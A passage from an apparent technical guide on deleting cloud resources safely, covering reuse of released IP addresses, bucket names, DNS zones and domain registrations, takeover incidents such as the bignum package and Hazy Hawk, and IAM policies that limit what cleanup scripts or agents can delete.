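Providers and cost-cutting tools encourage customers to release idle addresses. AWS's article on preventing accidental release also "highly" recommends it and suggests automating the process. But "idle" usually means only that no server has the address at the moment. A standby address for disaster recovery is meant to be idle, and partners may have had it in their firewall rules for years. CloudZero's *Delete Idle Address*, a cost tool's recommendation for Google Cloud, tells customers to check for such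 uses first, along with DNS records and application settings. A script that checks only whether an address is attached to a server will miss these uses, and an agent will look for them only if someone has told it to and given it access to the records.

For a single address, the saving rarely justifies the risk. If an engineer has to spend a day calling partners after a wrong release, that cancels many years of savings. Release is easier to justify for large numbers of short-lived addresses, such as those a test system reserves for an afternoon. Pauley and colleagues note that automated systems often manage these addresses and are less likely to leave references behind. An agent could reasonably release addresses that its own test system created and tagged as disposable, and only report the others.

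When the owner does want to give up an older address, this order avoids most of the trouble:

1. Search the company's DNS records, SNS subscriptions, code and settings for the address, and replace it with a domain name where possible.
2. Ask partners to remove it from their allowlists.
3. Attach the address to a small server that only logs incoming connections, and see who still uses it.
4. Detach it and keep it for a few months. If something fails, attach it again.
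5. Release it.

Keeping an address for 90 extra days costs $10.80 at AWS, plus the price of the small server while it runs. During that time the owner can still decide not to give up the address, a chance that AWS's release call doesn't provide.

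## Deleting a storage bucket whose name others can register

When owners delete a bucket, they lose both the files in it and the name that outsiders use to reach them. A backup can restore the files, but a stranger can still register the name and receive the requests that continue to arrive. Providers protect the files and the name separately. Google Cloud, for example, keeps a deleted bucket's files for a week by default but lets others register the name within seconds.

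### Emptying and deleting a bucket at S3

S3 is AWS's storage service. According to AWS's *Deleting a general purpose bucket*, users must empty an S3 bucket before deleting it, and AWS can't restore it afterwards. Deleting a bucket requires the s3:DeleteBucket permission, and users of the web console must also type the bucket's name.

Having to empty the bucket first doesn't slow anyone down much, because a single command does both:

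```
aws s3 rb s3://BUCKET --force
```

This command permanently deletes all the files and then the bucket, unless the bucket has versioning. With versioning, S3 keeps earlier versions of each file, and according to AWS's *Emptying a general purpose bucket*, an ordinary deletion only adds a delete marker. The files stay recoverable, and the command fails to delete the bucket, which isn't empty until someone explicitly deletes every version. If a bucket's contents matter, its owner should turn on versioning before giving an agent access.

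Deleting a bucket returns its name to the global namespace, where any account in the same AWS partition can register it. AWS divides its Regions into four partitions (the standard Regions, China, the US government cloud and the European sovereign cloud), and a name is unique only within its partition. Once someone registers the name, requests meant for the old bucket reach the new one, including requests that deliver data. For example, if a load balancer still writes its access logs to the old name, the new holder could receive the company's logs.

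The former owner can try to register the name again, but it may not be available immediately. In an older help article, AWS told customers that a deleted name is often usable again within a few hours but can take 48 to 72 hours, and advised them to wait at least 48 hours. That wait suits a team rebuilding a test system, but an owner who urgently needs the name back should keep trying from the start, because any account can claim it as soon as it becomes available.

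### Google Cloud keeps the files but frees the name

Google Cloud also refuses to delete a bucket that contains files or old versions of files. Google Cloud's *Delete buckets* gives one command that deletes a bucket with everything in it and a safer one that works only on an empty bucket:

```
gcloud storage rm --recursive gs://BUCKET
gcloud storage buckets delete gs://BUCKET
```

Unlike AWS, Google applies soft delete to the bucket as well as the files. The retention period for new buckets is seven days by default, according to Google Cloud's *Soft Delete*, and the owner can raise it to 90 days or turn soft delete off. Nobody can purge a soft-deleted bucket early, but a caller allowed to change the bucket's settings can turn soft delete off first and then permanently delete the files and the bucket.

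Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets* gives two commands for recovery, one to find the deleted bucket and one to restore it:

```
gcloud storage ls --buckets --soft-deleted --full
gcloud storage restore gs://BUCKET#GENERATION
```

The generation number distinguishes the deleted bucket from any other that has had the same name. The second command restores the bucket without its files, so it will be empty until the owner restores them in a separate operation. The web console can restore both together.

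An owner can restore a deleted bucket only if no live bucket has the same name, and Google Cloud lets anyone reuse a deleted name, typically within seconds. If a stranger takes the name, Google still has the old files, but the owner can't restore them until the new bucket is gone. If the stranger keeps the name until the retention period ends, the files are lost permanently. The stranger needs no access to the owner's account to cause this. An owner who deletes a bucket by mistake should therefore restore it at once.

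The owner's own deployment script can also block the restoration if it creates a new bucket when the old one is missing. This is easy to fix, because the owner can delete the new bucket and restore the old one straight away.

Two kinds of Google bucket names are harder for others to register after deletion. When a customer deletes a whole project, Google may not release the names of the project's buckets for weeks or longer. Google also requires proof of domain ownership for names that contain dots, so only someone who controls example.com can register a bucket called downloads.example.com.

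### Azure storage accounts

In Azure, the globally unique name belongs to the storage account, which can hold many containers of files. A file's web address includes the account's name, so deleting a single container doesn't free a name for others to register. Containers also have their own soft delete, for which Microsoft (2021) announced a default retention period of seven days in accounts that customers create in the web portal.

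A storage account doesn't have to be empty before someone deletes it. In Microsoft (2020), the announcement of account recovery, the company warned that deleting an account deletes all the data in it, including files, tables and disks. Soft delete for individual files doesn't protect against this. According to Microsoft's *Recover a deleted storage account*, the owner may be able to recover the account under these conditions:

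- The deletion happened within the past 14 days.
- Nobody has created a new account with the same name since.
- The account's resource group, the folder that contained it, exists. If it doesn't, the owner must create it again.
- If the account used a customer-managed key and someone deleted the key vault too, the owner has restored the vault first.

Microsoft calls recovery of a deleted storage account a "best-effort attempt" and doesn't guarantee it. It recommends locking the account to prevent accidental deletion. The lock protects the account and its name, but not the files inside.

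Azure holds a deleted storage account's name for 14 days. According to Microsoft's *Resolve errors for storage account names*, Azure refuses a recently deleted name to a customer from a different subscription and tenant (a company's directory of users), for security. Wilson, in *Azure Storage Account*, adds that the same tenant can reuse the name immediately, but doing so makes the old account unrecoverable. The main danger during those 14 days is therefore that a colleague or script inside the company recreates the account under its old name.

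After that, anyone can register the name, at least in principle. Kawamura (2026), in *help getting storage account created/restored*, asked why a name was still taken more than 14 days after its deletion. A Microsoft moderator replied that any Azure customer can take the name once the period ends, which didn't explain the delay. The moderator also wrote that nobody can reuse the name during the 14 days. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's condition that no new account has taken the name. Wilson's version fits that condition better.

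| | S3 bucket | Google Cloud bucket | Azure storage account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it be empty? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the owner recover it? | No | For 7 days by default, if the name is free | Often for 14 days, without a guarantee |
| Does the provider hold the name? | No | No | For about 14 days, against other customers |
| Who can take the name later? | Any account in the partition | Anyone, with proof for domain names | Any Azure customer |

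Azure's arrangement for names is the best of the three, but two weeks is short compared with how long outsiders keep using an old name.

### What arrives at an abandoned name

The best evidence is the watchTowr study described earlier. The abandoned buckets in that study received more than 8 million requests. These came from government networks in the United States (including NASA), the United Kingdom, Poland, South Korea and other countries, as well as from military networks, banks, universities, Fortune 500 companies and a major payment card network.

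More than a million of the requests were for files that list the components a program needs. Build servers fetch these lists automatically, so an attacker who answered the requests could have inserted malicious components into other companies' software. One bucket had belonged to a crash-reporting service, and many projects that used the service kept requesting it from that bucket after its makers had moved to a replacement.

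Another group of requests was for CloudFormation templates, which are files that tell AWS what servers, permissions and other resources to create in a customer's account. A maker of VPN appliances, which let staff connect to a company network from outside, had published links to templates in buckets it no longer held. Some requests came from accounts with the usernames of the maker's staff. Others apparently came from new appliances fetching their initial configuration, and anyone who supplied that configuration would have controlled the appliance.

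The references can be very old. The social network Houseparty closed in 2021, but its app still sent requests from almost 3,000 internet addresses. The programming project Emscripten removed a bucket from its documentation in March 2015, and people were still trying to download programs from it more than nine years later, though watchTowr notes that the documentation change doesn't date the deletion exactly. Even so, no waiting period a provider would plausibly offer could outlast references like these.

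An attacker could not have used all 8 million requests to infect computers. Some came from the Linux update tools apt and yum, which check a cryptographic signature and would have rejected a forged update. Mac apps that use the Sparkle updater also check who signed the new version. But the file that announces the update has no signature by default, so an attacker could have shown users a false notice telling them to download a new copy by hand. Criminals have used this trick before. watchTowr concentrated on names linked to governments, large companies and major software projects, so an ordinary company's forgotten bucket would probably receive far fewer requests.

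### The attack on bignum

An attacker registered the name of a deleted S3 bucket that bignum, a package in the public JavaScript library npm, had used. According to GitLab's security notice *GMS-2023-1685* (2023), bignum versions 0.12.2 to 0.13.0 could download a ready-made program file from the bucket during installation.

According to Checkmarx's *Hijacking S3 Buckets*, the attacker then put a replacement file in the bucket that did everything the original did, so the package worked normally. The file also collected user IDs, passwords, the computer's name and its environment variables, which are settings that often include credentials. It sent this data to the same bucket, hidden in the part of a web request that normally identifies the browser. A virus scan of the file found nothing.

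The attacker didn't change bignum's code, so a careful review of it would have found nothing new. Deleting the bucket had caused no obvious failure, because the package looked for a local copy of the file whenever it couldn't reach the bucket. Checkmarx describes the affected versions as mostly out of use, and the bucket's owner may well have thought nobody needed it any more.

Neither account gives the number of victims, but Checkmarx found dozens of other packages with the same weakness and registered their abandoned bucket names so that attackers could not. Version 0.13.1 of bignum no longer downloads program files.

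### Who should prevent the reuse of names

In its full reply to watchTowr's study, quoted in TechTarget's *WatchTowr warns abandoned S3 buckets pose supply chain risk*, AWS recommends that customers put unique identifiers in bucket names and make sure their applications refer only to buckets they own.

A unique identifier in the bucket name, such as a long random string, prevents two customers from choosing the same name by accident and attackers from guessing it. It does not prevent an attacker from copying the name out of an old manual or script. The second precaution works only for applications that the customer can still change.

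Harris of watchTowr told TechTarget that preventing the reuse of bucket names would "entirely kill this vulnerability class" at S3. He conceded that moving buckets between accounts would be a difficulty, but it seems solvable. AWS could reserve a deleted name for the account that last held it and let that account transfer it to another. Google already goes further with encryption keys and never reuses their names within a project.

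watchTowr's staff faced the problem themselves once the study was over. They couldn't delete the buckets, because their own report had just told every attacker which names were worth having. AWS took over most of them, and a few went back to their original owners. watchTowr found that returning a bucket safely takes more than an email, since someone first has to establish which person and department at a large company should receive it.

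### Names that AWS reserves for one account

In March 2026, AWS introduced account regional namespaces, which solve the problem for new buckets. A customer chooses the first part of the name and adds a fixed ending with the account's 12-digit number, the Region and the letters "an". For account 111122223333 in the Region us-west-2, a bucket for reports could have this name:

```
reports-111122223333-us-west-2-an
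```

AWS checks which account sent each request to create a bucket and rejects the request if the account number in the bucket's name belongs to another account. After a deletion, requests to the old name fail until the same account creates the bucket again. The deleted files are still lost, but no other account can take the name and respond to those requests.

Account regional namespaces cost nothing extra, according to AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*. The full bucket name is still limited to 63 characters, which leaves 37 for the customer's part in us-east-1. The feature isn't available in the Bahrain and United Arab Emirates Regions.

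The shared global namespace remains the default, so a person or agent who doesn't ask for the new kind of name creates another bucket with the old risk. AWS gives a policy that prevents this. It works for a single user or role, or as a service control policy for many accounts:

```
{
  "Sid": "OnlyReservedBucketNames",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Action": "s3:CreateBucket",
  "Condition": {
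    "StringNotEquals": {
      "s3:x-amz-bucket-namespace": "account-regional"
    }
  }
}
```

The policy applies only when a bucket is created, and AWS can't rename existing buckets into the new namespace. A customer can create a new bucket, copy the files and update its own software, but outsiders will still have the old name in their scripts and bookmarks. The customer should therefore keep the old bucket, even though it will look redundant after a successful move and someone is likely to delete it then.

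The fixed ending is also useful for limiting what an agent may delete. AWS allows new names to end in "-an" only in an account regional namespace, so this statement in the agent's policy lets it delete buckets with reserved names and no others:

```
{
  "Sid": "KeepGlobalBucketNames",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "s3:DeleteBucket",
  "NotResource": "arn:aws:s3:::*-111122223333-*-an"
}
```

As with other "deny" statements, the agent still needs a permission that allows deletion, and it must not be able to edit its own policy. The statement protects bucket names but not the files inside. If the agent runs `rb --force` on an older bucket, AWS deletes the files before refusing to delete the bucket. The files would be recoverable if versioning were on.

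### Keeping an empty bucket

Both AWS and Google recommend emptying an unwanted bucket and keeping it. An empty bucket takes up no storage, and as long as it exists nobody else can have its name. At S3, the following order leaves the steps that are hardest to reverse until late:

1. Log the requests, and send the log to a different bucket.
2. Repair the references that the log reveals.
3. Block public access, and wait for complaints.
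4. Empty the bucket.
5. Forbid its deletion, and label it so that people know why it exists.

CloudTrail doesn't record requests for individual files unless the customer turns this on. With this logging on, watchTowr could see which file each request was for and which IP address it came from. That is often enough to identify a forgotten program inside the company or a partner to contact. The log covers only requests made while logging is on, so an installer used once a year may not appear.

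Some references to the bucket are in the owner's code, settings and manuals, and others are in public software projects, whose maintainers may accept a correction. If the bucket has been supplying updates to installed software, the owner should use it to deliver one last update that points the software to a new address. The owner must also redirect any service that writes to the bucket, such as a load balancer delivering logs, and change or remove DNS records that point to it. If a stranger registers the bucket's name, those records can put the stranger's files on the owner's domain.

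This command then blocks public access:

```
aws s3api put-public-access-block --bucket BUCKET --public-access-block-configuration BlockPublicAcls=true,IgnorePublicAcls=true,BlockPublicPolicy=true,RestrictPublicBuckets=true
```

The owner blocks access before emptying the bucket because they can undo the block within minutes if something important fails. Like disabling an encryption key, this tests whether anything still needs the bucket. The block doesn't shut out accounts that the bucket's policy names individually, so the owner has to remove those permissions separately.

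Once enough time has passed without a failure, the owner can delete the files. In a bucket with versioning, an ordinary deletion leaves the old versions, which still take up storage. The owner can keep these for a few more weeks in case a file needs to be restored, then delete them too.

The empty bucket now looks like rubbish. A cleanup script or an agent with instructions to remove unused resources will probably list it first. A statement in the bucket's own policy prevents its deletion:

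```
{
  "Sid": "KeepThisName",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:DeleteBucket",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::BUCKET"
}
```

Elastic Beanstalk, an AWS service that runs web applications, adds a statement like this to the buckets it creates. AWS's troubleshooting advice for a bucket that won't delete includes removing the statement, so an agent shouldn't have permission to change bucket policies, which would let it follow that advice. A tag such as "purpose: keep name" may not stop software, but it can help people understand why the bucket is there, which makes them less likely to override the rule.

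Saving money is a poor reason to delete a bucket rather than keep it. watchTowr paid less than $3 per bucket for two months, including the logs and many searches through them, and its buckets attracted far more traffic than most. Having fewer buckets to track is a slightly better reason for a company with thousands of old ones. Deletion is fine if the name has never appeared outside the account, as with a randomly named test bucket that a script created that morning, or if AWS reserves the name for the account.

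### Checking who owns a bucket

Customers can also protect themselves from the other side, in the software that sends requests to a bucket. In September 2020, AWS launched the bucket owner condition, which lets a program state which account should own the bucket. AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* shows how to add it to an upload:

```
aws s3api put-object --bucket BUCKET --key backup.tar --body backup.tar --expected-bucket-owner 111122223333
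```

S3 first compares the account number in the request with that of the bucket's actual owner. If they differ, the request fails with "Access Denied". Without the number, a nightly backup could go to whoever had registered the old name, if the new holder allowed uploads, and the backup program would report success. This check works for all operations on files and most operations on buckets. When a program copies a file between buckets, it can check both owners.

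The check also catches a more ordinary mistake. In AWS's example, a developer builds an application with a bucket in a test account and forgets to change the setting before the launch. Customers' data then goes to the test account without an error. If each request had included the production account's number, the first upload would have failed.

S3 verifies only which account owns the bucket, so if a colleague deletes a bucket and creates an empty one with the same name in the same account, every request still passes the check.

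Harris told TechTarget that he didn't consider such checks relevant to watchTowr's findings, and he is probably right for most of the requests in the study. A plain web link can't include the account number, and an old installer won't send it unless its maker releases a new version that does. Programs that download software from someone else's bucket are better off checking a signature, as apt and yum do, because that works no matter who holds the name. The owner condition is most useful for a company's own backups, data transfers and internal applications, where the company knows the right account and can change the code.

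A failed ownership check returns the same "Access Denied" error as a missing permission. A person or agent in a hurry may remove the account number and see the error disappear, but the data may then be going to a stranger. Running `aws s3api list-buckets` in the expected account shows whether the company still owns the bucket.

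## Deleting DNS records, hosted zones and domain registrations

A website at www.example.com depends on three entries, and deleting any one of them takes the site offline:

- The registration gives a customer the use of example.com for a fixed time, from one to ten years for names ending in .com. The customer buys it from a registrar, which enters it with the registry, the organisation that keeps the list of all .com names.
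- The hosted zone holds the DNS records for example.com on a DNS provider's name servers. The registry's entry tells the rest of the internet which servers those are, and engineers call this pointer the delegation.
- A record in the zone gives the address of www.example.com.

An owner who saved a deleted DNS record's value can recreate the record within minutes. A deleted hosted zone can't be restored, so the owner has to create a new one, usually on different name servers. The former holder of a deleted .com domain has about a month to buy it back before anyone can register it.

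### Deleted records and cached copies

Computers usually query a resolver, often one run by their internet provider, instead of the owner's name servers. The resolver keeps each answer for the number of seconds in the record's time to live (TTL). Microsoft's example is 3,600 seconds, or one hour, but Azure accepts any value up to 2,147,483,647 seconds, or 68 years.

Suppose someone deletes a record with a TTL of one hour at 10:00. A resolver that fetched it at 9:59 gives out the old address until 10:59, while one that fetched it at 9:05 stops at 10:05. For a busy site, the share of resolvers that still have the record *t* seconds after the deletion is about

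1 − *t*/TTL

After 15 minutes, a quarter of the resolvers that had cached the record have dropped it. The outage therefore spreads gradually, and an engineer who tests the site just after the deletion will probably find it working.

Resolvers also cache the fact that a record doesn't exist, for a time limited by a value in the zone's start of authority (SOA) record. The limit is five minutes in the example zone in Microsoft's *Tutorial*, a guide to hosting a domain in Azure. If the owner of that zone recreates a deleted record at 10:15, lookups should work again for all users by about 10:20.

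The owner can recreate a deleted DNS record only with its old value. Route 53, AWS's DNS service, deletes a record only if the request repeats the record's current contents, so a program that logs its requests keeps a copy of every record it deletes.

DNS records can be lost even when their record set is protected from deletion. According to Microsoft's *How to protect DNS zones and records*, a caller who can update an Azure record set but not delete it can still remove every record in it, which has the same effect for users as deleting the set. A read-only lock on the record set prevents both updates and deletion.

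### Deleting a hosted zone

Route 53 deletes a hosted zone only if the zone contains nothing but the SOA record and the default name server (NS) records. The customer must also turn off DNSSEC, which uses signatures to let resolvers detect forged answers. AWS's *DeleteHostedZone* warns that nobody can undelete a zone and that someone could hijack the domain afterwards.

Having to empty a zone before deleting it prevents some accidents, but deleting the records causes most of the damage. An agent that responds to the error "HostedZoneNotEmpty" by deleting the records takes the website and email offline before it retries the zone deletion. Large zones are only slightly harder to empty, because AWS's *Backup and Bulk Deletion of Route 53 Records* provides scripts that delete thousands of records.

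Google Cloud's command for deleting a zone also works only if the zone contains just SOA and NS records, according to *gcloud dns managed-zones delete*.

At Azure, one request deletes the zone and all its records, and Microsoft can't undo it:

```
az network dns zone delete --resource-group GROUP --name example.com
```

An ordinary lock on the zone blocks this request, but its records inherit the lock, so nobody can delete a record set in daily work either. Microsoft suggests locking only the SOA record set. Azure can't delete the zone without deleting that too, so it refuses the whole request and leaves every record in place. People can still edit the other records as usual. This lock requires PowerShell:

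```
New-AzResourceLock -LockLevel CanNotDelete -LockName keep-zone -ResourceName "example.com/@" -ResourceType "Microsoft.Network/DNSZones/SOA" -ResourceGroupName GROUP
```

### Why a recreated zone stays silent

An owner who saved the records from a deleted zone can add them to a new one in minutes. The website may still be unreachable, because the registry's delegation lists the old zone's name servers and the new zone usually uses different ones.

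*Incorrect NS record returned for domain after re-creating hosted zone* describes a Route 53 customer who deleted a zone and recreated it with an automatic template. The template reported success, but the domain stopped working because its public NS records no longer matched the zone's. Costa describes the same problem at Azure in *I deleted my DNS Zone in Azure and recreated it. Now what?*, and was still waiting more than 24 hours later.

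Waiting doesn't help in either case. The owner has to copy the new zone's name servers (all four at Azure) into the registrar's settings. AWS says the change can take up to 48 hours to take effect, presumably because resolvers cache the delegation too. If the zone used DNSSEC, the owner also has to replace the old key's fingerprint at the registry, or resolvers that check signatures will reject the new zone.

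| | Route 53 | Azure DNS | Google Cloud DNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the zone be empty? | Yes, with DNSSEC off | No | Yes |
| Can anyone restore it? | No | No | No, only recreate it from a saved copy |
| Name servers of a recreated zone | Expect new ones | Assigned from a pool each time | Any free one of five groups |

Losing a zone is less final than losing a bucket name, because the owner still holds the registration and can point the domain to any DNS provider. But its records are lost immediately unless someone saved them, and a large company may struggle to reconstruct them from memory.

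### The DeleteDomain call

AWS is also a registrar. Until December 2021, customers could delete a registration only in the web console. Then, according to AWS's *Amazon Route 53 updates API actions* (2021), the company added an operation for programs, mainly for customers with many domains. The request contains only the domain's name:

```
aws route53domains delete-domain --region us-east-1 --domain-name example.com
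```

The delete operation works for most domain endings and returns an error for the rest. Two other things can stop a deletion, according to AWS's *Deleting a domain name registration*. The customer must first turn off the domain's transfer lock, which takes another API call. For some domains, AWS also emails the registrant, the person or company on record as the holder, and cancels the deletion if nobody approves it. An agent with stolen or borrowed AWS credentials can't approve the deletion without access to the registrant's mailbox. For other domains, AWS sends its only email after the deletion.

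AWS's *DeleteDomain* calls the deletion "permanent" and adds that the registry may hold the name briefly before releasing it. AWS has another operation, RestoreDomain, for getting the name back, so that wording could make an owner give up too soon. AWS's *Restoring an expired or deleted domain* explains that the request must come from the account that held the domain. The owner has to know the domain's exact name because it no longer appears in the console after the deletion. There is no charge if the restoration fails.

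A customer can prevent the deletion of zones and registrations with a policy:

```
{
  "Sid": "KeepZonesAndDomains",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "route53:DeleteHostedZone",
    "route53domains:DeleteDomain",
    "route53domains:DisableDomainTransferLock",
    "route53domains:DisableDomainAutoRenew"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The list includes turning off automatic renewal because it causes the same loss later, and nothing fails until the domain expires.

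### Grace, redemption and release

For generic domains, such as .com and .org, a deletion starts a redemption period of 30 days. Identity Digital's *Grace Periods Explained*, from a company that runs many generic endings, describes what follows:

1. During the 30 days, the registrar can restore the name.
2. If it does, it must send the registry a report within seven days. Otherwise the name goes back to "pending delete" and the redemption period begins again.
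3. If nobody restores the name, the registry holds it for five more days, during which nothing about it can change. Many registrars call this stage pending delete.
4. The registry then releases the name, and anyone can register it.

Only the registrar that managed the domain may restore it, according to DNS Belgium's *Restore domain*, a registry's technical manual. The owner can't look for a cheaper one, because Vercel's *Lifecycle of a domain*, a registrar's guide, notes that redemption also blocks transfers. Vercel charges a redemption fee plus the price of a renewal. At AWS, restoring a domain typically costs more than registering or renewing it, and AWS credits don't cover it. This command shows the current price for an ending:

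```
aws route53domains list-prices --region us-east-1 --tld com
```

A domain that expires gets more time than one that somebody deletes. AWS's *com*, its page on .com names, allows late renewal for 44 days after the expiry date, and only then does redemption begin. The two routes compare as follows:

| .com domain at Route 53 | Someone deletes it | It expires |
|---|---|---|
| Late renewal | Not available | Until day 44 |
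| Restoration for a fee | Until day 30 | Days 45 to 75 |
| Open to anyone | About day 35 | Day 75 to 80 |

AWS says the registry deletes an expired .com name on day 75 and doesn't mention the five-day hold, so an owner should assume the name is lost on day 75. Once the name is released, its former holder has no priority in registering it again. Identity Digital sends all registrars a daily list of the names in redemption and on hold, so other buyers can prepare to register a good name when it is released.

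AWS warns that if a customer deletes a generic domain within five days of registering it, the redemption period doesn't apply and anyone can register the name immediately. A company that registers a domain for a newly announced product may not get it back if a cleanup script deletes it two days later.

Country domains follow their own rules. According to AWS's *us (United States)*, a .us domain can be restored between 30 and 60 days after expiry, and the registry deletes it on day 65. AWS can't delete .uk domains. The holder has to cancel them with Nominet, the .uk registry, and the name becomes available to anyone within a few days. Some country registries delete expired names immediately, according to Vercel. The registrar Gandi lists the dates for each domain ending it sells in *Renewal Deadlines*, and owners should check them before deleting anything.

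Deleting a domain registration leaves its hosted zone in place, and AWS instructs customers to delete the zone afterwards. It is better to wait until the redemption period ends, when the domain can no longer be restored. According to DNS Belgium's manual, a restored domain returns to its earlier state, including its name servers, so the website comes back too if the zone still exists. Without the zone, the restored domain points to servers that have no records for it, and a stranger may be able to create the missing zone.

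### When the record outlives the resource

It is also a mistake to delete a server, website or bucket but leave the DNS record that points to it. If someone else can obtain the address or name in that record, they control what visitors see at the owner's domain. Security researchers call this a subdomain takeover.

A clear example comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as told by Portal and Burton (2025), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*, a report for the DNS security company Infoblox:

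1. The CDC ran a test application on Azure, under a name ending in azurewebsites.net.
2. A CNAME record, which makes one name an alias of another, pointed a subdomain of cdc.gov to the Azure name.
3. The CDC abandoned the application, and the record stayed.
4. An attacker created an Azure site with the old name.
5. Everyone who opened the CDC subdomain now reached the attacker's pages.

In February 2025, hundreds of links on the CDC subdomain appeared in search results, many of them for pornography, although the attacker never broke into the CDC's systems. The links ranked well because of the CDC's reputation. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed them and alerted Infoblox.

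A takeover can also expose the owner's users. Microsoft lists cookie theft among the risks. If a company's login cookie is valid for all of example.com, browsers also send it to a hijacked subdomain.

The missing resource can be a whole domain. Portal and Burton describe a case that the security company Guardio found, in which a subdomain of msn.com was an alias for a domain that was no longer registered. A spammer registered that domain for a few dollars and could then send email as MSN.

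### Hazy Hawk

Infoblox named the attacker in the CDC case Hazy Hawk, though the hijacking may be a service that several groups use. Hazy Hawk had taken over subdomains of dozens of large organisations since at least December 2023, including the state of Alabama, the Australian health department, the University of California, Berkeley, and the accounting firms Deloitte, EY and PwC. The abandoned resources were on Azure, AWS, Cloudflare, GitHub and several smaller services.

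One victim was a French government website for the Olympic Games. The government took the site down after the event without removing its DNS record, and Hazy Hawk took over the name in November 2024.

Hazy Hawk used these names for surprisingly ordinary crime, considering who owned them. Visitors who clicked on a promised video went through a chain of advertising systems to fake virus warnings, gift card scams or malware. The attacker copied the design of the US broadcaster PBS's website, but its copy had no working video player. When it hijacked S3 buckets, it sometimes wrote links with the bucket's name after AWS's hostname, so a filter that blocked the bucket by its usual hostname would miss them.

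Infoblox's *Hazy Hawk* rates the attacker's prevalence as "uncommon", and finding names that pointed to deleted cloud resources was hard in 2025. An unregistered domain produces a clear error, but most cloud providers return an IP address even for a resource that no longer exists. Portal and Burton believe that Hazy Hawk checked many names by hand and had access to large commercial archives of DNS answers. The search is probably getting easier. CircleID's commentary *From Forgotten to Exploited* argues that AI now makes abandoned resources easier to find, and that companies should monitor their DNS continuously instead of auditing it occasionally.

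### Five Treasury subdomains

Frieß and colleagues found no hijacks through recycled IP addresses, but in November 2026 the security company Intruder reported in *Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each* that it had taken over five subdomains of treasury.gov this way. It repeatedly requested Elastic IP addresses from AWS until it received ones that the subdomains' DNS records still pointed to.

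Intruder made 28 takeovers in a 48-hour sweep, according to *Researchers Took Over Five US Treasury Subdomains for $3 Each* (Faisal, 2026). Intruder reported the Treasury's five records, which have since been fixed, and says it accessed no government data.

The low cost makes sense if the attacker will accept any victim. If a provider picks at random from *N* free addresses and forgotten DNS records point to *k* of them, an attacker needs on average *N*/*k* draws to hit one. In a pool of 2.7 million, getting one particular address takes about 2.7 million draws, while hitting any of 1,000 addresses with forgotten records takes about 2,700.

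These tests by researchers don't show that criminals do the same, but a company can no longer rely on the size of the pool to protect an old record. Faisal's article reports that Amazon has no plans to close the gap.

### A delegation without a zone

A domain is also open to takeover if its delegation still points to a DNS provider where its zone no longer exists. An attacker can open an account with that provider and create a zone for the domain. If the provider puts the new zone on the name servers in the delegation, the attacker controls all of the domain's DNS records.

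This gives an attacker more than a single forgotten alias does. The attacker can set up email and add subdomains. Van Holsteijn points out in *How to take over a subdomain in Google Cloud DNS* that the attacker can also obtain certificates for the name. An owner who regains control should therefore check for certificates issued in the meantime, because they can still be valid.

Providers make this possible by letting customers create zones for domains they don't own. They have a good reason, since a customer moving a domain has to prepare the new zone before changing the delegation.

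Google Cloud assigns every public zone to one of five groups of name servers and never puts two zones with the same name in one group, so an attacker may need several tries to reach the right group. Google asks for proof of ownership only before it fills the last free group, so anyone can use the other four. The check does help against another attack van Holsteijn describes, in which the attacker fills all the groups so that the real owner can't create a zone.

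Infoblox calls attacks on such delegations Sitting Ducks. They are far more common than Hazy Hawk's method and easier to prepare. Portal and Burton write that random sampling finds thousands of possibly vulnerable domains every day, and that attackers have hijacked tens of thousands since 2020. The second figure is the better measure of harm because the first may include domains whose providers block the attack.

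### What providers do about it

Azure has the most countermeasures. Verification tokens protect the owner's domain, and the others keep strangers from obtaining a deleted resource's name:

- App Service, which hosts websites, reserves a deleted site's name so that, as Microsoft puts it, no other customer can take it before the owner recreates the site.
- Verification tokens are text records in the owner's zone. While they exist, Azure refuses to connect the domain to a site in anyone else's subscription.
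- Unique default hostnames add a random code and the region to a site's name, and no other customer can recreate the result. Microsoft extended them to two related services, Functions and Logic Apps, in January 2026.
- Microsoft's *Generally available* announced reservations for an older hosting service, Cloud Services, and Microsoft offers similar protection for the DNS names of public IP addresses.

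Azure already had name reservation in 2022, but Hazy Hawk still took the CDC's old Azure name by February 2025, so the reservation had either ended or didn't cover this site. A unique hostname gives stronger protection because it doesn't depend on how long Azure reserves a name for its former customer. Unique hostnames work much like the bucket names that AWS reserves for an account, and neither protects names that customers created earlier.

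Azure can also alert owners to DNS records that point to a deleted site, according to Microsoft's *Azure Defender for App Service introduces dangling DNS protection*. The alert comes after the record has been left behind, so someone still has to fix the record before an attacker exploits it. Microsoft advises customers who find such a record to work out why nobody removed it along with the resource.

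### The safe order of deletion

Owners should delete the pointer before the thing it points to, and wait for the caches to expire in between. For a server or website, the steps are:

1. Export the zone, and save its list of name servers.
2. Search all the company's zones for records that point to the resource by name or address.
3. Delete those records.
4. Wait at least as long as their TTL.
5. Delete the resource.

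The export takes one command at each provider:

```
aws route53 list-resource-record-sets --hosted-zone-id ZONE_ID > zone.json
az network dns zone export --resource-group GROUP --name example.com --file-name example.com.zone
gcloud dns record-sets export example.com.zone --zone=ZONE_NAME --zone-file-format
```

Microsoft's *az network dns zone* documents a matching import command that creates a zone from the saved file. Route 53 lists records in a different format from the one its change requests require, so the owner should prepare and test a conversion script in advance.

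Suppose the record has a TTL of one hour. If the owner deletes the record at 10:00 and the website at 11:00, no resolver that respects the TTL will send visitors to the old name once it is free. If the owner deletes the website at 10:00 and the record at 10:05, some visitors can still reach a new holder of that name until 11:05. If the owner never deletes the record, this risk continues indefinitely.

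The owner can also use the wait in step 4 to find out whether anyone still needs the website. While the resource exists, the owner can end the outage by recreating the record. A wait of a few weeks is therefore better than an hour for a service that people use only occasionally.

Automatic tools often get only part of this right. Terraform, for example, deletes a record before the server it refers to if both are in the same configuration, but it doesn't wait for cached copies of the record to expire. If another team manages the record, Terraform doesn't delete it.

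AWS's *Deleting a public hosted zone* says that before deleting the zone for a subdomain such as shop.example.com, the owner should delete the subdomain's NS record from the example.com zone and wait for that record's TTL to expire. Before deleting the example.com zone itself, an owner who wants to keep the domain should change the name servers at the registrar and wait 48 hours.

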